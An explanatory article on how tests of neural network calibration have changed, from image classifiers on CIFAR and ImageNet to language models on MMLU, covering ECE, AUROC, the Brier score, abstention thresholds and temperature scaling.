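# How the tasks used to test neural network calibration have changed

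## What calibration means and what a test of it needs

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are correct. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer. If a model gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence and about 800 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only 600 are correct and underconfident if 950 are.

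Calibration matters whenever someone has to decide whether to rely on a single answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a human doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. This only works if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low.

Since 2017 researchers have tested neural network calibration first on labelled images, then on multiple-choice exams, then on open factual questions, and lately on sets of short questions, where they also record when a model declines to answer. The idea of calibration has stayed the same, and the usual example comes from weather forecasting.

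### The weather forecaster

A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) considers a forecaster who states a probability of rain every day. If he is well calibrated, then over a long run it rains on 30% of the days when he said something close to 30%, and the same holds for every other probability he states. His calibration curve plots the share of wet days against the stated probability, and for a well-calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal. The check needs only forecasts and outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on each day.

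Dawid did not think that calibration alone made a forecaster good. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning, regardless of conditions, would have a perfect calibration curve, because the curve pools all the days. Dawid's theorem points to a stricter test. The test selects days by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand, then compares the average forecast with the share of those days on which it rained. If the rule selects days that follow a wet day, the forecaster who always says 30% passes only if it rained on 30% of them.

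### From a curve to a number

For a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, Guo and colleagues write the same condition as a formula. The network returns a predicted label Ŷ and a confidence P̂, the true label is Y, and calibration is perfect when

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A network is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p is correct. This condition covers only the label that the network picks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes it from a stricter one, which also requires the probabilities of all the other labels to be right, and uses the weaker condition because it is more practical.

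No finite test can check even the weaker version exactly, because confidence varies continuously and two answers rarely share the same value. Researchers usually sort answers into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct. A bar chart of the results is called a reliability diagram, and it is a stepped version of Dawid's curve. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from just two answers out of ten thousand.

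Expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, deals with that by weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 60% confidence. Of the first 60, 48 are right, so the accuracy is 80% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. Of the other 40, 26 are right, so the accuracy is 65% and the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

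Because ECE uses absolute values, it does not show that this model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. The result also depends on the bins. With only two bins, divided at 50%, all 100 answers fall into the upper one, where average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 74%. The two errors then partly cancel, and ECE drops to 0.04. Very narrow bins raise ECE instead. A bin that holds one answer at 90% confidence has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so its gap is at least 0.10 however well calibrated the model is. Some papers therefore report a second version as a check. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), for example, computes ECE with bins of equal width and again with bins that each hold the same number of answers.

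### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model can behave like the forecaster who always says 30%. If it is right 40% of the time and says "40%" after every answer, its ECE is zero. But because every answer has the same confidence, that confidence can't be used to choose when the model should abstain, that is, give no answer and say something like "I don't know". *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats a standard criticism that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a trivial predictor can reach the minimum even if its predictions don't match the real probabilities.

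This model lacks discrimination, the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination. The model that always gives 40% confidence ties on every pair, so it scores 0.5. The model in the worked example has 74 right answers and 26 wrong ones, which makes 1,924 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and 940 are ties, so the model discriminates only weakly, with an AUROC of about 0.59.

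A model can also be badly calibrated but separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Imagine one that is right on 40 questions out of 100 and states 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. With ten bins, its ECE is about 0.58, which is very poor, but its AUROC is a perfect 1. This model is much easier to fix than one that always states the same confidence, because anyone with enough graded answers can put a cut-off between 98% and 99% or convert the stated numbers into accurate ones. Dawid similarly mentions that if it rains on 20% of the days for which a forecaster says 30%, the listener might do best to read that 30% as 20%. If a model always states the same number, converting it cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

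For deciding when to abstain, the ranking of answers by confidence often matters more than the confidence values themselves. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that may refuse to answer. Researchers in this field track both accuracy on the questions the model answers and coverage, the share of questions it answers. If the model in the worked example withheld its 40 less confident answers, accuracy would rise from 74% to 80% and coverage would fall from 100% to 60%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

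The Brier score is meant to capture calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The worked example scores 0.194. A model that gave the same answers with 74% confidence every time would score 0.192, slightly better, because the first model's miscalibration raises its score more than its weak discrimination lowers it. If the first model's two confidence levels were corrected to 80% and 65%, it would score 0.187, the best of the three. The Brier score is harder to game than ECE, but it does not show how much of a poor score comes from calibration and how much from discrimination, so papers commonly report it alongside the other two measures.

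None of these measures counts false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model whose every answer is wrong has zero calibration error if it gives each one 0% confidence.

### Four choices behind every test

Before computing a calibration score, testers must decide what answers the model may give, where its confidence comes from, who or what judges whether an answer is correct, and whether the model may abstain and what score it gets for abstaining. Results from two tests that make different choices are not directly comparable, even when both are called ECE.

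When a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, its probabilities over the list add up to 1, and the highest is a natural measure of its confidence. With four options, the highest cannot be below 25%. Free-text answers have no such minimum, and the probability of a particular string of words is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the answer, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. For example, "4 July 1776" and "July 4th, 1776" are the same date, but each wording has its own probability.

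Confidence can come from the output probabilities, from a figure the model states, or from repeated sampling, where the tester asks the same question several times and takes the share of matching answers. A stated figure may not be on a meaningful scale, and agreement between samples can only be measured in coarse steps, which are 20 percentage points wide with five samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives both problems as reasons to prefer AUROC, which uses only the order of the scores, over ECE.

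A language model's calibration can also depend on its stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large corpus of text. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies in that text, so pretraining encourages a kind of calibration, as Kalai and colleagues show, but only about what text comes next. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, for example by rewarding responses that people rate highly. This stage has other aims, such as reducing false statements, and pursuing them does not by itself keep the probabilities calibrated. A result for a pretrained model therefore may not hold for the assistant made from it.

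Judging is simple when the answer is a label or a letter, apart from mistakes in the answer key. Free text needs a judge that recognizes that 1.5 and 3/2 are the same number, and testers often use a grader model, a second language model that compares the answer with a reference. Graders also make mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. These mistakes change the measured calibration. If a grader accepted six of the twelve wrong answers in the worked example's 90% group, the group would be scored as 54 right out of 60, or 90%, and ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.02 with no change in the model.

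ECE bins only the answers a model gives, so it leaves out any question the model declines. If the model in the example declined the 40 questions on which it gave lower confidence, its wrong answers would fall from 26 to 12, but its ECE would rise from 0.08 to 0.10 because only the overconfident group would remain. A test that allows abstention therefore needs a score that accounts for it.

### When a guess pays

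The simplest such score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, and subtracts an error penalty L for a wrong answer. Let q be the model's chance of being right. Answering then earns, on average,

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L = q − L(1 − q).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when q − L(1 − q) > 0. Collecting the terms in q gives q(1 + L) > L, and hence

q > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

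A model should answer if its confidence is above the threshold t and abstain if it is below. The worked example shows how the best policy changes as the penalty grows.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Points for answering all 100 | Points for answering only the confident 60 | Points for answering none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74 | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 48 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −4 | 12 | 0 |
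| 9 | 0.9 | −160 | −60 | 0 |

The row for L = 0 is binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, as Kalai and colleagues prove in general form. At L = 1, the total divided by the number of questions is the net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. At L = 3, withholding the less confident group of answers raises the total, because that group is right 65% of the time and the threshold is 75%. At L = 9, neither group is accurate enough to be worth answering.

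A tester can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. Giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error leads to the same decisions, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L. Kalai and colleagues find the reward easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. They call a question "open rubric" when it includes the scoring for errors and abstentions. A closed-rubric question omits the scoring, so the model cannot adjust to the penalty.

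The threshold rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published it in 1970 as the optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition. In its modern textbook form, an error costs 1, a refusal costs c, and the system refuses when its highest probability is no more than 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold t above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through c = 0.2, which corresponds to L = 4. The decision then depends only on whether the highest probability exceeds 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

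A test with one fixed penalty therefore requires only that a model's confidence fall on the correct side of one threshold. Calibration over the whole range begins to matter when the penalty varies and the model's stated confidence determines whether it answers. At L = 5, the threshold is about 0.83. The model in the worked example states 90% confidence on the 60 questions in its confident group, so it would answer all of them. It would get 48 right and 12 wrong, for a score of −12 points, whereas abstaining on all 60 would score zero.

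## CIFAR-100 and ImageNet: confidence over a fixed list of labels

In image classification, all four choices are simple. The network must assign each image to one class from a list that the dataset's makers fixed in advance. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and tiny 32-by-32-pixel colour images, while the ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 classes and ordinary photographs.

For each image the network's last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

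pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Suppose the list has only three classes, cat, dog and horse, and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives 84%, 11% and 4%, so the answer is "cat" with 84% confidence. The tester counts the answer as right if it matches the single label that people gave the image. The network cannot abstain, and with K classes its confidence cannot fall below 1/K, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

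### More accurate networks, worse confidence

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana showed that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the networks then in use. On CIFAR-100 they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet had a much lower error rate, 28% against LeNet's 45%, but a higher ECE, 0.165 against 0.049. The ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's was close to its accuracy.

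Their explanation starts from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. A large network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower this loss by raising its confidence. Late in the training of one ResNet on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images got worse, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse. ECE also grew when Guo and colleagues made a ResNet deeper or wider, and when they reduced its weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which designers were using less and less. They did not claim that these changes caused the overconfidence.

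*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* concluded in 2017 that calibration was getting worse as networks became more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, LeNet's expected calibration error was 0.030 and the newer networks' ranged from 0.033 to 0.046. The paper tested no older network on ImageNet for comparison. Later image models weakened the claim. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found in 2021 that some of the most accurate ones, such as the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated.

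### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues also found that a single number could remove most of the miscalibration. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same constant T before the softmax, so the confidence becomes

q̂ = maxₖ [ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) ]

With T = 1 nothing changes. A higher T evens out the probabilities, and as T grows without limit the confidence approaches 1/K. In the three-class example, T = 2 turns the logits into 2, 1 and 0.5 and lowers the confidence in "cat" from 84% to 63%. The answer is still "cat", because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change their order, so accuracy stays the same. After training, the tester chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of labelled validation images.

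The table shows some of the results, with ECE computed over 15 bins.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet, 5 layers | 15.6% | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.5% | 0.104 | 0.012 |
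| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 22.6% | 0.063 | 0.020 |

More flexible corrections did no better, and some did much worse. Matrix scaling, which learns a weight for every pair of classes, needs about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-100. With only 5,000 validation images, it overfitted, and the ResNet's ECE rose from 0.165 to 0.255. Vector scaling, which allows a different constant for each class, ended up with nearly the same constant for all of them. The miscalibration was therefore mostly general overconfidence, which T can correct.

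### The same labels on damaged images

Guo and colleagues assumed that the validation and test images came from the same source. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet as usual, then damaged the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities each. This gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. A blurred photograph of a ship keeps the label "ship", so the tester can still compute accuracy and ECE. Accuracy will fall on the damaged images, so a network must lower its confidence by the same amount to stay calibrated.

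The experiment compared a plain network with several methods for improving its probabilities. These included temperature scaling, with T chosen on undamaged images; dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off; and an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the corruption increased. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over the corrupted versions.

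| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on lightly damaged images but much less well on badly damaged ones. Its ECE was 0.18 or more on a quarter of the damaged CIFAR-10 sets, while Guo's scaled ResNet reached 0.008 on clean CIFAR-10 images. A value of T that suits clean images is no longer right once accuracy has dropped, and the method does not adjust it. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the gain.

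Ovadia and colleagues compared methods and concluded that good calibration on clean images does not usually carry over to damaged ones. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared architectures and found that the models with the best calibration on clean ImageNet images also tended to have the best calibration on altered and unusual images. The Vision Transformer's calibration declined more slowly than that of older designs.

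Ovadia and colleagues also showed their CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. CIFAR-10's classes are all animals and vehicles, and the networks have no "none of these" option, so every answer they can give is wrong. Because there was no correct label to compare against, the researchers looked only at how the networks spread their probabilities across the classes. Even a network that gave each of the ten classes 10%, the lowest confidence possible, would be overconfident, since its accuracy on these images must be zero. In a smaller experiment, networks trained on handwritten digits, which also lacked that option, mostly gave high confidence to images that were not digits.

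### One label as the truth

A calibration test on images also depends on the labels. To build ImageNet, its makers searched the internet for images of a given class, then asked online workers whether the class was present. About 49,000 workers took part, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook. Because the workers judged one class at a time, they could accept a label even when a better one existed. One school bus, for example, was labeled "passenger car".

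Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, rechecked the labels of the 50,000 validation images. They kept the original label where six models all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged each of several candidate labels, which were shown together. About 29% of the images they relabelled either contained several objects or belonged to a class with a duplicate under another name, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When any acceptable label counted as correct, the accuracy of a 152-layer ResNet rose from 78.2% to 84.8%.

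Beyer and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration, but a rough comparison with Guo's figures suggests that the new labels could have a large effect on calibration. Guo's 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.055 on ImageNet, so its average confidence was at most 5.5 points above its accuracy. The new labels raised the accuracy of a similar network by about 6.5 points. If they did the same for Guo's, its accuracy would be slightly higher than its average confidence, so it would no longer be overconfident on average. The comparison is rough because the two networks came from different training runs, and because the new label set leaves out 3,163 images for which no candidate label passed, so some of the rise may come from dropping difficult images.

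Scoring against a single label can also penalize a network for reasonable uncertainty. Photographs in ImageNet's "desktop computer" class usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which have their own classes. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official one on only 29.9% of these images. Noisy Student, one of the most accurate models they tested, matched it on 71.1%, apparently because it had learned which of the correct labels the labelling process tended to produce. A network that divided its confidence evenly among the objects in the picture would score worse, even though the labels for those objects are all correct.

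The same thing happens when people disagree about a single object. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the share of people who chose each class.

Suppose that for each of ten blurry images, 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog, and the official label is the majority's choice. A network that reproduces the human judgments will answer "cat" with 70% confidence each time, and all ten answers will match the label. Its accuracy is then 0.30 higher than its confidence, so the test rates it as badly underconfident, even though its confidence equals the share of people who saw a cat.

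Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on single labels did not match the uncertainty in human judgments. In one comparison, they further trained an already trained VGG network on either single labels or the share of people who chose each label. They scored both versions by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. Against the single labels, the two versions scored almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.21. The difference was clear only against the human judgments, where the version trained on single labels scored 0.54 and the other scored 0.34. Human disagreement is also an imperfect standard, since the participants sorted 200 images each for $1.50 and some of the spread is probably careless clicking.

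### Why the setup does not carry over to text

This setup also works for text classification, but it is harder to apply when a model writes its own answer. Guo and colleagues also tested networks that sorted news articles into 20 categories, and temperature scaling cut the ECE on that task from 0.080 to 0.041.

An image network has one output for every answer the tester might mark as correct. A question such as "Who discovered penicillin?" has no such list unless the tester supplies lettered options. A language model's softmax gives probabilities for the next token, so multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one wording of a claim rather than of the claim itself. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each of them 90%, the whole string has a probability of about 35%, even if the only uncertainty is about phrasing. Temperature scaling does not solve this, because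 dividing the logits by T changes the confidence in each token but does not determine how to combine the token probabilities into confidence in a claim.

Image tests also expect a label for every image, so they cannot measure how well a model decides for itself when to abstain. A tester can imitate abstention afterwards by discarding every answer below some level of confidence, as Ovadia and colleagues did when they plotted accuracy against confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also gave each discarded answer a fixed penalty. It compared two models, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as the tester discarded no more than 70% of the answers. In both studies the tester set the cut-off, whereas a language model that writes "I don't know" makes that decision itself.

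The methods developed on image tests are still used for models that choose from fixed labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026), a guide to fast alternatives to large language models, teaches readers to compute ECE, draw a reliability diagram and fit T on a validation set for encoder-based classifiers, which return a label instead of writing text. Temperature scaling itself is also still a research subject, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) studies its mathematical properties.

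## MMLU: confidence over four lettered options

A question with four lettered options gives a language model a fixed list of answers to choose from, like the one an image network has. The best-known exam in this format is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for American graduate-school and medical licensing exams. Each question has one correct letter, so a tester can grade an answer just by checking it against the key.

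### From next-token probabilities to confidence

The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject. Up to five solved examples may follow, which makes the test "few-shot"; with no examples it is "zero-shot". The prompt ends with the question, its four options and the word "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the tester reads only the probabilities for A, B, C and D.

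One of the sample questions asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100. Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Rescaled over the four letters |
|---|---|---|
| A (75) | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| B (76) | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| C (22) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| D (23) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.25 | – |

The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.75, and dividing each by 0.75 gives the last column. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the same step as a softmax over only the four letters' logits.

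The largest value is the model's confidence, so this model correctly answers B with 68% confidence. The tester can then compute accuracy, ECE and AUROC exactly as for images. However, rescaling hides how much probability the model gives to tokens other than the four letters. If the letters' probabilities before rescaling were a tenth as large, and other tokens had the remaining 92.5%, the model would rarely answer with a letter, but its confidence in B would still be 68%.

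### GPT-3 in 2020

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the test on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter pretrained model. It got 43.9% of the questions right few-shot and about 37.7% zero-shot. Three smaller versions scored close to 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy in that subject. Zero-shot, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation was 0.63. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. Some of the confident mistakes were near misses. For example, when asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, but the correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs.

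Averaging by subject is a coarse check, because overconfident and underconfident answers within a subject cancel out. It is also noisy. The smallest subjects have 100 test questions, so at 40% accuracy the standard error is about 5 points, and a perfectly calibrated model would still show a gap between confidence and accuracy of 10 points or more about one time in 25. A 24-point gap is much too large to be noise. GPT-3 had received no assistant training, so pretraining alone evidently did not guarantee calibrated confidence in the lettered options.

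### HELM makes calibration a standard column

Two years later, a Stanford group included calibration in a general comparison of language models, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). HELM tested 30 models from 12 organisations with the same prompts on 16 core scenarios, including MMLU. It used seven kinds of metric, including a binned calibration error. Earlier evaluations had covered an average of 17.9% of those scenarios per model, and HELM raised the figure to 96%.

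HELM found no general rule connecting accuracy with calibration. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, more accurate models were worse calibrated, consistent with Guo's claim about neural networks, but on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they were better calibrated. The relationship also depended on the prompt. Liang and colleagues report that details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%, so calibration figures obtained with different prompts are hard to compare.

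### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The most cited calibration result on MMLU is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show the pretrained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU. The pretrained model's curve lies close to the diagonal, and OpenAI describes the model as "highly calibrated". Post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made calibration significantly worse.

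Unlike the usual reliability diagram, these plots bin the probability of every option, not just the one the model picks. Each question therefore contributes four points, most of them at low probabilities. If a model gives its first choice 95%, splits the rest evenly, and has its first choice right 80% of the time, its ECE over first choices is 0.15. The other three options each have a probability of 1.7% and are correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.05. Pooling all four gives (0.15 + 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.075, half the first-choice ECE. The before-and-after comparison is still fair because both plots use the same method, but a number computed this way is not comparable to an ordinary ECE.

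The comparison is strong evidence about GPT-4 itself, because the questions and the way of reading confidence stayed the same and only the training differed. The change in calibration does not appear to come from lost knowledge. On the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, the pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained one 74.0%, although scores on individual exams moved by more than 10 points in both directions.

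The plots don't show which part of post-training worsened calibration, and OpenAI withheld the details of its training method. They also cover only one model, so the result may not hold for others. The test uses the probability of a letter immediately after "Answer:", whereas people normally let an assistant write sentences. A model could have badly calibrated letter probabilities and still express doubt sensibly in prose, or the reverse.

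*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's confidence was fairly accurate on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right only 55% of the time.

### The same pattern in open models

Later work on open models supports the finding that post-training worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) lists several groups that reported this effect, starting with Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Luo and colleagues measured ECE on MMLU for post-trained versions of three open models and got 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.167 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.238 for Gemma-3-27B. The post-trained Qwen model's confidence clustered near 100%, while the pretrained version's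 confidence covered a wide range.

They also compared the inner layers of pretrained and post-trained versions. On questions where both versions chose the same letter, the layers behaved much alike, but the post-trained version was more confident in its final answer. On questions where they chose different letters, the two diverged sharply at one intermediate layer. Temperature scaling, with T fitted on labelled questions, still removed most of the calibration error, reducing ECE to 0.015 for the Llama model and 0.023 for the Qwen model. This suggests that most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence, as it was in Guo's image networks.

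*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides the best clue to which part of post-training is responsible. It compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The first had only pretraining. The second also had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The third added direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, uses a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, while preference training does not. The experiment grouped written answers by meaning instead of using the probabilities of answer letters, so it supports the GPT-4 result only indirectly.

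A second possible cause is the reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2025 finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are right.

### A quarter of the marks for guessing

A model that guesses at random gets about 25% on MMLU. If GPT-3 had reliably answered some questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest, its score of 43.9% would mean that it reliably answered about 25% of the questions and got the other 19 points by chance.

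MMLU usually uses binary grading and has no "I don't know" option, so a model that can't determine the answer can only guess. A penalty of L = 1/3 for each wrong answer would make a blind guess score zero on average, since ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0.

The 25% floor on confidence also means that MMLU cannot test calibration at lower confidence levels, where abstaining matters most. A model that has no information about which option is correct should report 25%, because a random guess has that chance of being right. Without the options, its chance of writing the correct answer may be close to zero.

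A tester can still check whether confidence is a good guide to when a model should abstain. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) did this with all 14,042 test questions. GPT-3.5 had 63% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.78, and Google's PaLM 2 had 51% and 0.73, so both models' confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Pooling subjects can also hide miscalibration, according to *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024). The paper found that LLaMA-65B had a lower ECE over the whole of MMLU than on most of the 57 subjects individually. A model can be overconfident in law and underconfident in biology, for example, and still appear well calibrated overall. Some of the difference is probably an artefact of having few answers in each bin, since some subjects have only 100 questions. But a doctor asking medical questions needs the model to be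 calibrated in medicine, which the overall ECE does not measure.

### The order of the options

The letters themselves affect the probabilities. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter and ran the test again without solved examples. Two of their models show the size of the effect:

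| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

On 1,000 questions whose correct answers were spread evenly, LLaMA-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

To correct for this, Zheng and colleagues treat the observed probability of a letter as the product of a prior for the letter and a belief about the option printed beside it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model's belief is 50% in the correct option and one sixth in each of the others, and its priors for A, B, C and D are 35%, 27%, 22% and 16%. Its confidence in the correct option is then 62% if that option is at A and 36% if it is at D. The model picks the same option both times, so its accuracy would not change.

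The remedy is to run each question four times, once for each rotation of the four options, and average the results. Zheng's group found a method that needs fewer runs. It estimates the priors from about 5% of the questions and divides them out of the predictions on the rest.

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias toward certain options comes from the letter and how much from the position. When Zheng's group removed the letters and had GPT-3.5-turbo write out its chosen option, the imbalance between letters nearly vanished. Shuffling the letters made little difference. They concluded that the letters were the main cause. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the evidence from shuffling inconclusive, because the effect of shuffling varied widely between models. It found a bias in every model it tested, with and without solved examples, and replacing the letters with rare symbols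 changed the bias unpredictably.

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers through all four positions on an exam for teachers and found that some models still avoided D. The models' scores on the original exam hardly differed from their averages over the four positions, because the correct answers were already spread fairly evenly. A preference among the letters can therefore distort a model's confidence on individual questions while barely changing its total score.

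### Answering without the question

For some questions, the correct answer can be guessed from the options alone. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It was right on 39% of held-out MMLU questions, while random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

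They call this a lower bound on how many questions a model can solve from the options alone, since a better classifier might find more patterns. The result does not prove that an ordinary model relies on those patterns when it can also read the question. But the possibility complicates calibration tests, because a model that was right 39% of the time from the options alone, and reported 39% confidence in each answer, would be perfectly calibrated without using the questions.

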